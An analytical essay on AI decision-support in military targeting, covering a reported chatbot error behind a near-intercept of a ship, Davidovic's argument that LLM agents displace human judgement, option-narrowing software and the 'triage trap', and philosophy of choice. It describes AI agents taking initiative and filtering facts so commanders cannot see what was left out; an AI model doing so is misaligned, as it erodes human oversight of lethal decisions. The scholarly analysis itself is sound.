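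*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of how an analyst at a special operations command used AI. The analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached a false conclusion about what was on board. The analyst had AI write this up as well, in the usual format of an intelligence report. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

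CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that it is also unknown exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error was discovered. Keating still calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the public facts don't establish it, because an analyst who checked the chatbot's answer and misread the intercepts in the same way would have produced the same report.

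If CNN's sources are right, the error began with the chatbot, which produced the false statement about the cargo. The analyst passed that statement on without discovering that it was wrong. The readers were even less able to catch the mistake, because they apparently didn't know they were reading a chatbot's output. Readers can normally infer from a familiar format that someone has taken the usual steps, such as checking where each piece of information came from, but in this case AI had produced the format too. CNN also reported that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

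Human agency also worked in this case, though late, because someone had access to the material behind the finished report, time to check it before the boarding, and the authority to stop the boarding.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In April, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) had already defended a stronger claim in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, arguing that, for one kind of AI in one part of the targeting process, human judgement can no longer do what people want it to do.

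Davidovic's argument is about agents based on large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots. These agents combine an LLM with tools and a memory so that they can plan and carry out a task in several steps. She is concerned with agents that fuse data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle where lives are at stake. She accepts that other military uses of agents may be compatible with human control.

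Older fusion software follows goals that people set in advance, such as raising an alarm when something crosses a perimeter. An agent can take an order in ordinary language during an operation. In Davidovic's example, a commander believes a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent searches all the available sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with reasons.

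Her first premise is that an agent doing this takes over initiative and interpretation from people. Initiative includes choosing when to collect more data, which sensor to send and when to ask a human. If the agent's memory contains a case in which tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour, then when it encounters a similar vehicle it might accept a lower level of confidence than usual, or send a second sensor, without consulting anyone. Interpretation includes working out what conflicting reports mean. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides how to reconcile them.

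Two other features make this transfer more complete. The agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, so it also interprets what the commander wanted. Its memory also keeps changing, so it can respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent knew something more or made a mistake. Davidovic says that the authority to make morally and legally important choices moves to the machine, along with the authority to form the beliefs on which those choices rest.

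The second premise is that fused data largely explains why a force struck one target and not another. If someone asks why a missile hit one warehouse rather than the one across the road, the natural answer is that intelligence indicated there were rockets in the warehouse it hit.

The third premise sets a minimum standard for human judgement. People want human judgement in decisions to use force for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Davidovic argues that for any of these purposes, the judgement must at least be part of what explains and justifies what happened. She means explanation in the everyday sense, what someone would mention first if asked why events turned out as they did. A human's approval can be necessary for an attack to happen and still not meet this standard. Similarly, a clerk who forgets to lock a gate is a cause of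 the burglary that follows, but the clerk's judgement explains very little of it.

Together, the premises imply that when an agent fuses the data, the part of the process that best explains the strike contains no human judgement. A person who then reasons only about what the agent selected does not exercise the kind of judgement the third premise requires. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot use such agents for this work and still meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that diplomats are negotiating at the United Nations.

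Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that a human need not decide at every step, but thinks the earlier judgement no longer explains the result when it is too far removed from it. An agent that rewrites its own subgoals and draws on a changing memory may do things that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain.

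The second objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously, and says that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But the agent makes far too many small choices for a person to follow as they happen, so the supervisor would need another AI tool to watch the first, and that tool would have to interpret too. The supervisor would also be judging whether the agent is performing as expected, rather than whether there are families beside the warehouse.

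The third objection is that a human still makes the final decision about the target. Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer gives a prosecutor some of the evidence in a murder case: someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby, and the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used. The officer leaves out that the suspect has an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor brings the charge, and months later the defendant turns out to be innocent. The prosecutor charged an innocent person mainly because of what the officer chose to include and leave out, and the fact that the prosecutor wrote and filed the papers explains little. A military officer who approves a strike based on an agent's selection is in the prosecutor's position.

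It is uncertain how soon this will matter in practice. Davidovic uses Lattice, a battle-management platform from the company Anduril, to show what fusion software does. But she says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on an LLM-based agent, and it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. As evidence of intent, she cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, in which it promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a 100-million-dollar prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

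### Human staffs filter too

The first premise depends partly on how the agent is designed. Davidovic says that even when developers write fixed rules for consulting a human, the language model will have to interpret those rules. But she also recommends building parts of the agent that no language model interprets. If that is possible, developers can limit how much of the initiative the agent has.

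The most doubtful step is the inference from "the agent selected the facts" to "the human did not exercise judgement". Commanders have always reasoned from facts that others selected, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do most of the targeting work. If reasoning from someone else's selection involves no real judgement, then hardly any commander of a large modern force has exercised it, with or without AI, which is a conclusion few people who demand human control would accept.

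The prosecutor analogy has the same problem, because a human police officer filters the evidence. It shows that the choice of evidence can explain a wrongful charge, but not that human judgement was missing, since the officer's judgement explains the charge well.

Davidovic's best answer is that the diplomats' demand applies to the whole process and doesn't require the judgement to be the commander's own. If a human staff filters the facts, an investigator can find the person who weighed them and ask why the alibi was missing, but there is no such person if an AI agent filters them. This answer supports her conclusion about the process. However, the third objection was about the commander's agency, and the answer does not show that a commander who works with an AI agent has any less of it than one who works with a secretive staff.

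Her standard also requires only that human judgement be part of the explanation. Suppose two officers receive the same fused picture of the warehouse, which includes the families next door. One approves the strike and the other refuses because the danger to the families is too great. Their judgement explains the difference, whoever assembled the picture. If the agent left the families out, both officers might approve, and the agent's selection would then explain the result. So the premise holds when the missing fact would have changed the decision and the officer has no good way to discover it. But an officer can't tell from the selection alone whether such a fact is missing.

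Whether the officer can find out depends on what produced the selection. A commander can ask an analyst where a report came from and whether anyone disagreed, and can learn over months which analysts to trust, though this is less reliable than it sounds. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources. A user can also question a language model, but the answer is more text from the same system, which somebody has to check against the original material.

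The two cases of 2026 fit this narrower version of the argument better than the original. At Minab, the decisive omission was of a human analyst's note, and it arose between two databases and the people who kept them. So filtering can defeat a commander's judgement without an agent. In the case of the ship, a chatbot did take over part of the interpretation, and for a while aircraft were in the air because of its mistake. The officers preparing the operation were in the prosecutor's position until somebody went back to the underlying intelligence.

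They could do that for one ship. If an analyst needs two hours to reopen the sources behind a target, then 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, would take 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A force could employ that many, but Maven appeals to armed forces partly because it needs so few people. A force that cuts its staff as far as Maven allows will have nobody left to look for the alibi.

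## How one option or a short list narrows the decision

Even with perfect intelligence, a commander can choose only among the plans they know about. Suppose the rockets are in the warehouse, the images are a few minutes old, and the commander knows all about the families next door. The commander could bomb the building tonight, wait and attack the trucks on an empty road, send a ground patrol, keep watching, or leave the rockets alone. If the screen shows only one option, with the bomb, aircraft, and time already chosen, the commander has to think of the others unaided in whatever time is left.

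The option set is the range of actions, including not attacking, that a decision-maker actually has before them. Software can shrink this set long before anyone presses "approve", often because of choices made by people the commander has never met.

### From many plans to one screen

Software that recommends attacks first generates courses of action by combining the targets, aircraft, weapons and times in its database. Its developers and the staff who maintain the database have therefore already decided what it can propose. For example, if it has no ground patrols to work with, it may produce 40 options for attacking a warehouse, all of them bombings, even if a raid is possible.

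It then scores each course of action by stated aims, such as destroying the rockets, sparing civilians and protecting the crew. Suppose bombing the warehouse tonight has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the rockets and is expected to kill three civilians, while attacking the trucks on the road tomorrow has a 70 per cent chance and endangers no civilians. If the formula deducts ten points for each expected death, the road attack scores higher, by 70 to 65. If it deducts five, the bombing scores higher, by 80 to 70. Under the rule of proportionality, somebody must weigh civilian lives against military advantage in the particular attack. Whoever sets the deduction makes a rough version of that judgement in advance, for every attack.

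If the software learned to score from examples, perhaps nobody chose the deduction. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that trainers may accidentally reward the wrong thing. A system could then learn to rank easily confirmed targets above more valuable ones.

Next, the software drops most of the candidate plans. Some would break a fixed rule, such as an order not to fly over a neighbouring country. Others fall below a cut-off, which a programmer may have set to keep the screen readable. Commanders can check the plans they see, but they can't notice that one is missing unless they think of it themselves.

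The software ranks the remaining plans. It puts a plan that scores 81 above one that scores 80, even if the estimates behind both could easily be wrong by 20 points.

Interface designers decide how many plans appear and how they look. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a set of general guidelines, recommends listing the most likely option first. It says designers can also preselect that option where this suits the app, so that people need not read the others. This saves time in a music app, but it would let an officer using a targeting screen approve a strike without comparing it with the other options.

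The commander may have made some of these choices. A commander who set the deduction for civilian deaths and looked at which options the cut-off removes could reasonably regard the short list as a product of their own judgement. But if a contractor set both the deduction and the cut-off two years ago, the commander is choosing within limits they may not know exist.

### Four effects on the option set

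The most obvious effect is that good options are missing, because the software either didn't generate them or dropped them. The officer sees a sound plan for bombing the warehouse and has no reason to suspect that the trucks will be alone on the road at dawn.

A list can also offer little real choice because its options are nearly identical. If it contains three strikes with the same bomb at nine, half past nine and ten o'clock, whatever is wrong with one is probably wrong with all three. Ranking by a single score encourages this, since similar plans tend to get similar scores. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of consumer choices, found a related problem when agents built on language models chose on people's behalf. In one part of the study, people and agents each picked the same number of options, such as films, from a list of 150, and using agents made the choices less distinctive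 and less diverse. Consumer choices differ greatly from decisions about air strikes, but a planning tool that favours typical solutions could lose unusual plans in the same way.

Ranking can steer attention even when no information is removed. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a training exercise in which he or she played on the side that used an AI system to monitor a hotel's cameras. The system failed to recognise a role-player who left by a side exit with lowered head and a simple disguise, and it ranked that camera's footage below better matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the footage was still available, but without the other sensor nobody would have had a reason to look.

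Finally, "do not attack" and "find out more" don't appear as options. The officer can usually press "reject", but that is not the same as choosing to wait. The screen shows estimates of success and civilian harm for each strike but none for waiting. An officer who wants to hold off has to work out what another six hours of watching would gain, then defend that choice against plans that already have numbers. If the display included a line such as "watch until six; 60 per cent chance that the trucks leave; no expected harm to civilians", the officer could compare waiting with striking. Without such a line, an officer can carefully compare ten strikes without considering whether to strike at all.

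### Twenty ways to deal with the rockets

To separate these effects, suppose there are 20 feasible courses of action against the rockets. Yesterday, families who had fled fighting elsewhere moved into an empty office building across the yard, and the system has no record of it. Sixteen of the 20 options would endanger the families too much. The other 4, including the attack on the road, are acceptable.

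This calculation assumes that the system's choice of what to display is random with respect to the missing fact, so each of the 20 options is equally likely to appear. With three options on the screen, the chance that all three are unacceptable is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18, or 49 per cent, so the chance that at least one is acceptable is 51 per cent. In general, with *k* different options on the screen, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − C(16,*k*)/C(20,*k*), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*.

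| On the screen | Chance of at least one acceptable option |
|---|---|
| One option | 20% |
| Three variants of one plan | 20% |
| Three different options | 51% |
| Five different options | 72% |
| Ten different options | 96% |

The variants give only 20 per cent because they either all succeed or all fail. For example, if the big bomb endangers the families at nine o'clock, it also endangers them at ten.

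The commander's choices depend on whether he or she knows about the families. Suppose a patrol reported them this morning. A commander who sees one option will find it unacceptable four times out of five, and can then refuse it, work out another plan with the staff, or ask the system for its next suggestion. A commander who keeps asking until an acceptable plan appears will see 4.2 suggestions on average, including the acceptable one. This works well if each request takes seconds, but badly if each takes ten minutes. With three different options, the commander can pick a safe plan immediately about half the time. With three variants, the commander can usually choose the hour of the strike but not whether it endangers the families. Ten different options will almost certainly include a safe plan, but the commander still has to find it.

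If the commander chooses without knowing about the families, the choice has a 20 per cent chance of being acceptable, whether the screen shows one option or ten. More options help a commander who knows something that the system does not. They might also help one who learns it while choosing, for instance if seeing a large bomb listed beside a small one leads the commander to ask who lives nearby.

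The numbers 20 and 4 are arbitrary, and the assumption of randomness will often be wrong. A system that favours small blasts would tend to rank the safe plans highly, even without data on the families. If all four were in its top ten, in random order, a list of three would include at least one of them 83 per cent of the time. A system that favours speed and certain destruction might put all four in the bottom half, and then even a list of ten would contain none of them. How a system scores plans can therefore matter more than how many it shows.

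Commanders may also want alternatives even when they have all the facts, because they value different things. One commander might accept more risk to the crew for the sake of the families than another would. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites earlier research in which a single recommendation introduces substantial bias when users' preferences vary.

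### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, uses the term "triage trap" for workflows in which AI determines which options reach the commander. The system filters out competing targets and shows only the "best" one, which the commander then approves.

Talbert insists that the triage trap differs from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, whereas a commander in the triage trap never sees the other targets. Training people to be sceptical may help them weigh the options they can see, but they can't question the absence of a plan they have never heard of. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets, competing hypotheses or explicit uncertainty, even if that takes longer.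 Without such a rule, Talbert expects institutions that reward speed to narrow the choice before any commander notices.

The evidence for the trap as a separate failure is thin. Talbert cites the Patriot crews who contributed to shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, but concedes that they could see the contrary signs and gave them too little weight. Talbert also cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. Operators reportedly spent little time on each proposal, and Talbert infers that other targets or the option not to strike either never reached them or were available in theory but not in practice. A lack of time could explain this just as well as a lack of options could.

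The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. A commander who could ask what else is possible, but doesn't because the system is usually right, is relying too much on the system's list, which is automation bias applied to the list as a whole. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, describes attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. If an option appears on the fourth page of a list and the officer stops reading before then, the effect is the same as if the system had left it out.

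Talbert's best point is that an enemy who learns what a system ranks highly can build decoys to match. A list of ten targets could then consist entirely of decoys, and even a commander who compared them carefully would choose one. Open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert describe decoy artillery and misleading movements that drew strikes away from the real forces, and the side that was deceived lost about half its strength. Talbert admits that the details are limited.

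Human staffs also narrow the choice, sometimes to a single plan. US Army guidance from 2023 lets a commander who is extremely short of time direct the staff to develop only one course of action. But that commander has considered the time available and knows that the staff looked for only one. Software may narrow the choice every time, even when there is no hurry, and possibly without anyone telling the commander.

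### A target about to move

Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an operation in which the narrowing is less obvious. A system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and gives analysts a ranked list of targets. Each entry shows a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The system then matches aircraft and other platforms with munitions to minimise the risk to civilians and friendly forces.

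Then new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move. The analyst asks the system to generate the options again, using only assets already in position. It produces a single revised course of action, with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer can now weigh the risk that the target will escape against the greater danger to civilians.

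This system behaves well by showing the drawbacks of its proposal, and several people consider the proposal. The software is also not solely to blame for the loss of options, because the analyst excluded everything not already in position. But by the time the commander has to decide, the choice is between using the larger munition and letting the target go. Following the target with a drone and striking it later with something smaller could be better than either. A commander who sees only the revised plan may assume the larger blast is unavoidable, whereas knowing about the analyst's instruction would let them ask what the options would be without it.

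Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". One remedy they propose is to require human operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. This could catch a school that the system has labelled a barracks, but reviewers would not see a better target or a safer plan that the system had dropped. To find those, somebody has to examine the discarded options, or at least a sample of them.

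### Extending human control to decision support

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that the demand for meaningful human control must cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons. They reason that one of the human's jobs is to act as a fail-safe, and that catching mistakes the machine can't detect by itself takes time.

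Sometimes the threat itself leaves little time to decide. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but officials would have to spend some or all of the time saved checking that the alarm was real. In other cases, superiors create the time pressure. Unnamed sources in the Israeli military told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a target.

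Amoroso and colleagues expect two mental habits to make people under such pressure favour whatever the machine displays. The first, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", is to build the best story from the available information and treat missing information as if it did not exist. The second is anchoring, in which later judgements stay close to an initial suggestion. People can see the listed targets immediately, but assessing them, rejecting them and proposing something different takes effort.

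Psychologists have documented both habits in general, but Amoroso and colleagues report no test on targeting staff. If targeting staff do share these habits, designers could also put them to good use. A commander who sees "keep watching" on the screen will presumably give it more thought than one who has to remember the option.

The three scholars therefore require that decision-makers be able to assess whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, form considered judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. These abilities all concern what the system has presented. A commander with one plan on the screen, two hours and a good staff could do all of this and never hear about the attack on the road. Philosophers dispute whether a person with only one option can still decide freely, but this commander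 plainly has less power over what happens to the families. To cover that loss, the requirement would have to include a way to find and restore what the software left out.

### Experiments on the number of options

Researchers have tested how the number of options affects people's decisions, but not in targeting. The most informative experiment, reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), used a game about forest fires. The 1,600 participants, recruited online, each played ten rounds. The forest was a grid of 100 squares. At each turn the player chose one burning square to put out, while the fire spread partly at random to neighbouring squares. A neural network trained on the game scored every burning square, and the software let the player choose only from squares with scores close to the best.

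The software rescaled the network's scores so that the worst square had 0 and the best had 1. It then offered the player every square that scored at least 1 − ε, apart from a little random variation, where ε (epsilon) was a number between 0 and 1. The player could choose any burning square when ε was 1, but normally had only the square the network scored highest when ε was 0.

Players did best with ε at about 0.1, where their results were 29.65 per cent better than those of people who could choose any burning square and 2.31 per cent better than the network's alone. A player with only one square to choose carries out the network's decision, so the 2.31 per cent is roughly what people added by choosing from a short list instead of following a single recommendation. Most of the gain over unaided players therefore came from removing bad moves from their options.

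This result is evidence against the view that more options always lead to better decisions. It is weaker evidence about the warehouse, because the network and the players both had the state of the game to work from, and the game had no equivalent of the families across the yard. The game also had one agreed aim, whereas commanders have to weigh several against each other. Straitouri and colleagues looked for the ε with the best average result, but that setting could still remove the only acceptable plan in a rare case. They acknowledge that they studied a toy game and that high-stakes uses would need further attention to safety.

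They also describe ε as the level of human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for full agency. That is too simple if agency includes understanding. A player who has no idea how fire spreads has little agency, even with 30 burning squares to choose from. On the other hand, their players were more constrained than a commander who can override the list, because they could not save a better square they spotted outside it.

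One older experiment has a more military setting but did not vary the number of recommendations. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults a simulated command task with three enemy units and six friendly artillery units. This allowed 18 possible pairings of target and gun, though distance ruled some out. The software recommended one pairing, and participants had ten seconds to decide. The map showed all the units, but the button for checking the recommendation displayed only the distances relevant to that pairing. Participants could easily verify that the recommended pairing was plausible, but had to work out for themselves whether another was better.

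A proper military test would compare one option, several similar options, several different options, and a list that includes waiting. Researchers could borrow a measure from *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 participants judged whether a theme was present. It measured their ability to tell cases apart separately from their readiness to say yes. Some participants got only a recommendation, some could explore alternatives to it, and others had only the evidence or no AI help at all.

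The difference could matter for strikes. Suppose one officer approves 90 per cent of the good strikes and 30 per cent of the bad ones, while another approves 70 per cent of the good and 10 per cent of the bad. If good and bad proposals are equally common, both officers are right 80 per cent of the time, but the first approves three times as many bad strikes. A display that made the second officer decide like the first would leave accuracy unchanged. Researchers could also ask officers whether they felt they had decided on their own initiative. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) asked participants about this in a study of advice from several AI systems on 50 prediction tasks. However, people may feel free even when choosing among nearly identical options.

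### When AI adds options

AI can also widen the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI is best used as an "option generator" for human commanders. People under stress get tunnel vision or wrongly believe that they must either shoot or do nothing. Software could quickly suggest other courses of action and set out the arguments for and against each. French and Lindsay add that the software must never offer only one option, because it then becomes "the voice of authority".

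French and Lindsay apply the idea to the killings in Haditha, Iraq, in November 2005, when US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians after a bomb killed one of their own. According to research they cite, the Marines' emotional state kept them from noticing that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. A system might have reported neutrally that the car carried no heavy load, and reminded the Marines that the rules of engagement forbade them to fire unless fired upon. Even without listing plans, the system would have made it easier for them to see that they could hold their fire.

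The calculation about the 20 plans supports the idea. If an exhausted staff can think of only three of them, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 51 per cent. If the software adds five different ones, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But a staff that sees the software's five first may anchor on them and never think of its own three.

 

Long lists take time to read, and officers may not have it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* assumes that people decide how much attention to give by weighing what they could learn against the effort of learning it, which fits a targeting cell well. At the pace that US Army leaders want, each member of a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per target. If an officer needs 18 seconds to test a plan against what they know, they have time for four plans. A list of ten then gives them a 62 per cent chance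 of reading an acceptable plan, rather than 96 per cent, and a list of four different plans would do just as well. When a missile is seconds away, even two options may be too many. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people in such cases, and wants to protect time for judgement mainly in deliberate and strategic strikes.

French and Lindsay's rule is also easy to satisfy without giving the commander a real choice. Three variants of one bombing plan would comply, and so would one serious plan beside two absurd ones included to make it look good. A useful rule would require options that differ in ways that matter to the decision, such as who is in danger and whether the commander can still call off the attack.

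Their model also contains a tension, because they want the software to generate options that balance legal, ethical and practical limits, but they want people to interpret the law. To leave out disproportionate attacks, the software has to apply some interpretation of what is disproportionate. Few commanders would regret losing a plainly unlawful plan, but the same filter could remove a lawful one, such as the warehouse raid, if the software rates it as too dangerous for the troops. A commander might accept that danger to avoid harming the families. If the software kept the raid on the list and flagged the danger, the commander could decide whether it was reason enough to reject the raid.

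## Whether a free decision needs alternatives

According to an influential argument in philosophy, people can be fully responsible for an act even when they had no alternative to it. Research on fire officers also suggests that experts often settle on a plan without comparing it with any other. Both cast doubt on the premise behind the complaint about short lists, which is that a commander with fewer options has less agency.

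### Responsibility without alternatives

People often defend themselves by saying they had no choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch, and we blame Kurt until we learn that a bully forced him or someone had brainwashed him. Such excuses seem to depend on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. Until the late 1960s most philosophers took this principle for granted, though the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes had not.

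The principle gives only limited support to the complaint about short lists. An officer who sees one strike on the screen can usually press "reject", so she could have acted differently, and the lack of a second plan doesn't excuse her. Pressure makes this less clear. The encyclopedia describes a man who hands his wallet to a mugger. He was physically able to refuse, but no reasonable person would have. An officer whose superiors punish every refusal may be in much the same position, however many plans the screen shows.

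The philosopher Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, ranks his counterexample among the most influential arguments in contemporary philosophy. The counterexample works just as well when the person deciding is a commander.

Colonel Varga has one plan on her screen, to bomb the warehouse tonight. She knows about the families next door, but she approves the strike because she believes that the rockets will kill far more people in the next town if they leave the building. Unknown to her, a general who wants the strike has hidden a device in her headset that monitors her brain. If she had been about to refuse, the device would have made her decide to approve. She was never about to refuse, so it did not intervene.

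In Frankfurt's version, a man called Black stands ready to interfere with another called Jones. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. To explain how Black can know what Jones will choose, Frankfurt supposes that Jones's face always twitches before he makes one of the two choices.

Varga could not have decided otherwise, but it would be strange to excuse her on that ground, because she would have done the same thing for the same reasons without the device. Frankfurt concludes that she can be responsible even though she had no alternative.

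Frankfurt argues that a threat excuses people only when it explains why they acted. He compares two men who each decide to do something and then receive a terrible threat ordering them to do it. One panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. The other would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. Only the first has an excuse. Frankfurt therefore replaces the old principle with a narrower one: people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done anything else.

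The critics' main reply starts from Frankfurt's concession that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. The same is true of Varga. They say we hold her responsible for approving the strike on her own, and she could have avoided that, because the device would have produced the approval if she had been about to refuse. Frankfurt's defenders answer that this alternative is too slight to matter. Varga would not have refused anything. She would only have given a sign that she was about to, and the device would have taken over. The critics are right that the example leaves her some alternative, but it is hard to see how the power to give off a warning sign could make her responsible for a bombing.

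Even if Frankfurt is right here, his argument does not justify the one-option screen. His test is to remove whatever closed off the alternatives and ask whether the person would still have acted as she did. Without the device, Varga would still have approved the strike. But suppose the software also dropped a plan to attack the trucks tomorrow on an empty road, and Varga would have preferred that plan. Then she bombed the warehouse partly because the other plan was missing, and Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to ignore its absence. Narrowing the options passes his test only if the commander would have picked the same plan from the full set.

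Varga is still responsible for approving the strike when she could have refused it. But someone can be responsible for a decision without having made it well. Captain Reed was responsible for approving a strike without opening the file, and that was poor deliberation. So an armed force can't show that its officers decide well by showing that it can fairly blame them for their decisions.

Some philosophers hold that agency itself, and not only responsibility, requires alternatives. They start from the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. If a noise wakes you or you blush, you could not have avoided it, so on their view it isn't something you did. But as the encyclopedia notes, an addict with an irresistible craving still seems to *take* the drug, which is awkward for this view. Even if the view is correct, a working "reject" button satisfies it, because refusing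 the strike is an alternative. The dispute over short lists is about how much choice a commander should have beyond that minimum, which raises the question of how to measure choice.

### Counting options

Economists have studied this question. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked when one set of options offers a person more freedom than another, and proposed three axioms for ranking such sets.

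1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. A commander who can only bomb and a commander who can only wait both have no choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank against each other.

Together these axioms imply that a set A offers at least as much freedom as a set B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A. By the first axiom, {bomb} ties with {raid}. By the third, adding the road attack to both makes {bomb, road} tie with {raid, road}. In the same way, {road} ties with {wait}, so adding the raid to both makes {raid, road} tie with {raid, wait}. Therefore {bomb, road} ties with {raid, wait}, although the two sets share no options. The same argument shows that every pair ties with every other pair, and by the second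 axiom every pair beats every single option. The reasoning extends to larger sets.

Counting options therefore implies that a list with the same bombing at nine, half past nine and ten o'clock offers more freedom than a choice between the bombing and the road attack. Hardly anyone would accept this about a real commander, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". But the three axioms looked reasonable, so anyone who rejects the result has to say which of them is wrong.

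Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, attributes the problem to the first axiom. He weakens the other two, so that adding an option need not increase freedom, and adding the same option to two sets may make them tie even if one ranked higher before. The only rankings that then satisfy all three axioms are those that count options, count them up to some maximum, or treat all sets as equally free. None of these depends on what the options are. Foster thinks the first axiom makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the options except how many there are.

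The economist Amartya Sen criticized the same axiom. It implies that a person who wants to walk home is equally free whether their only option is to walk normally or to hop on one leg. Sen called this absurd because the freedom a set of options gives people depends on what they have reason to want. Counting options also ignores how varied they are, as the list of three bombings shows.

Sen, however, thought that options other than the best one also count. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a lecture given before Pattanaik and Xu published their result, he pointed out that a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Choosing something is therefore different from just doing it. Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S, and treats it as a different achievement from choosing x from a smaller set. If an armed force's log stores the approved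 strike (x) but not the plans that were on the screen (S), it leaves out part of the choice.

Jones and Sugden tried to specify which added options increase freedom. They call an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. An added option increases freedom if it is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. This rule contradicts the first axiom, though it seems right. Suppose every reasonable commander would prefer the road attack to the bombing. Then adding the road attack to a set with only the bombing increases freedom, but adding the bombing to a set with only the road attack does not. The set with both plans is therefore freer than {bomb} but only as free as {road}, so {bomb} and {road} cannot tie.

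One can still defend the axiom. A commander whose only plan is the road attack is in a better position than one who can only bomb, but perhaps not a freer one, since neither has a choice. Sugden later made a related point. If a commander faces three difficult plans and someone adds a fourth that is clearly best, the choice becomes easy and calls for less judgement. Options can be valuable both because they lead to better results and because they give people something to deliberate about. In decisions about force, better results must take priority, so nobody should hide a safe plan from a commander to let her exercise her judgement on three dangerous ones.

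Foster discusses a measure of freedom for people who do not yet know what they will want, and it may be the most useful one for a targeting screen. One list offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. Before a patrol reports back, Varga doesn't know whether there are families in the office building across the yard. If it is empty, she will want to bomb the warehouse, at nine or at ten. If families have moved in, she will want to attack the trucks on the road. A list with one bombing and the road attack is as good as a list of three bombings if the building is empty, and better if families have moved in, so the shorter list offers more freedom. This also explains why three variants of one plan did no better than a single plan in the example with 20 courses of action.

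The measure leaves many lists unranked, because each may be better in some circumstances. It also requires somebody to specify in advance which preferences the commander might have, so a designer who never imagined families in the office building would see nothing wrong with the three bombings.

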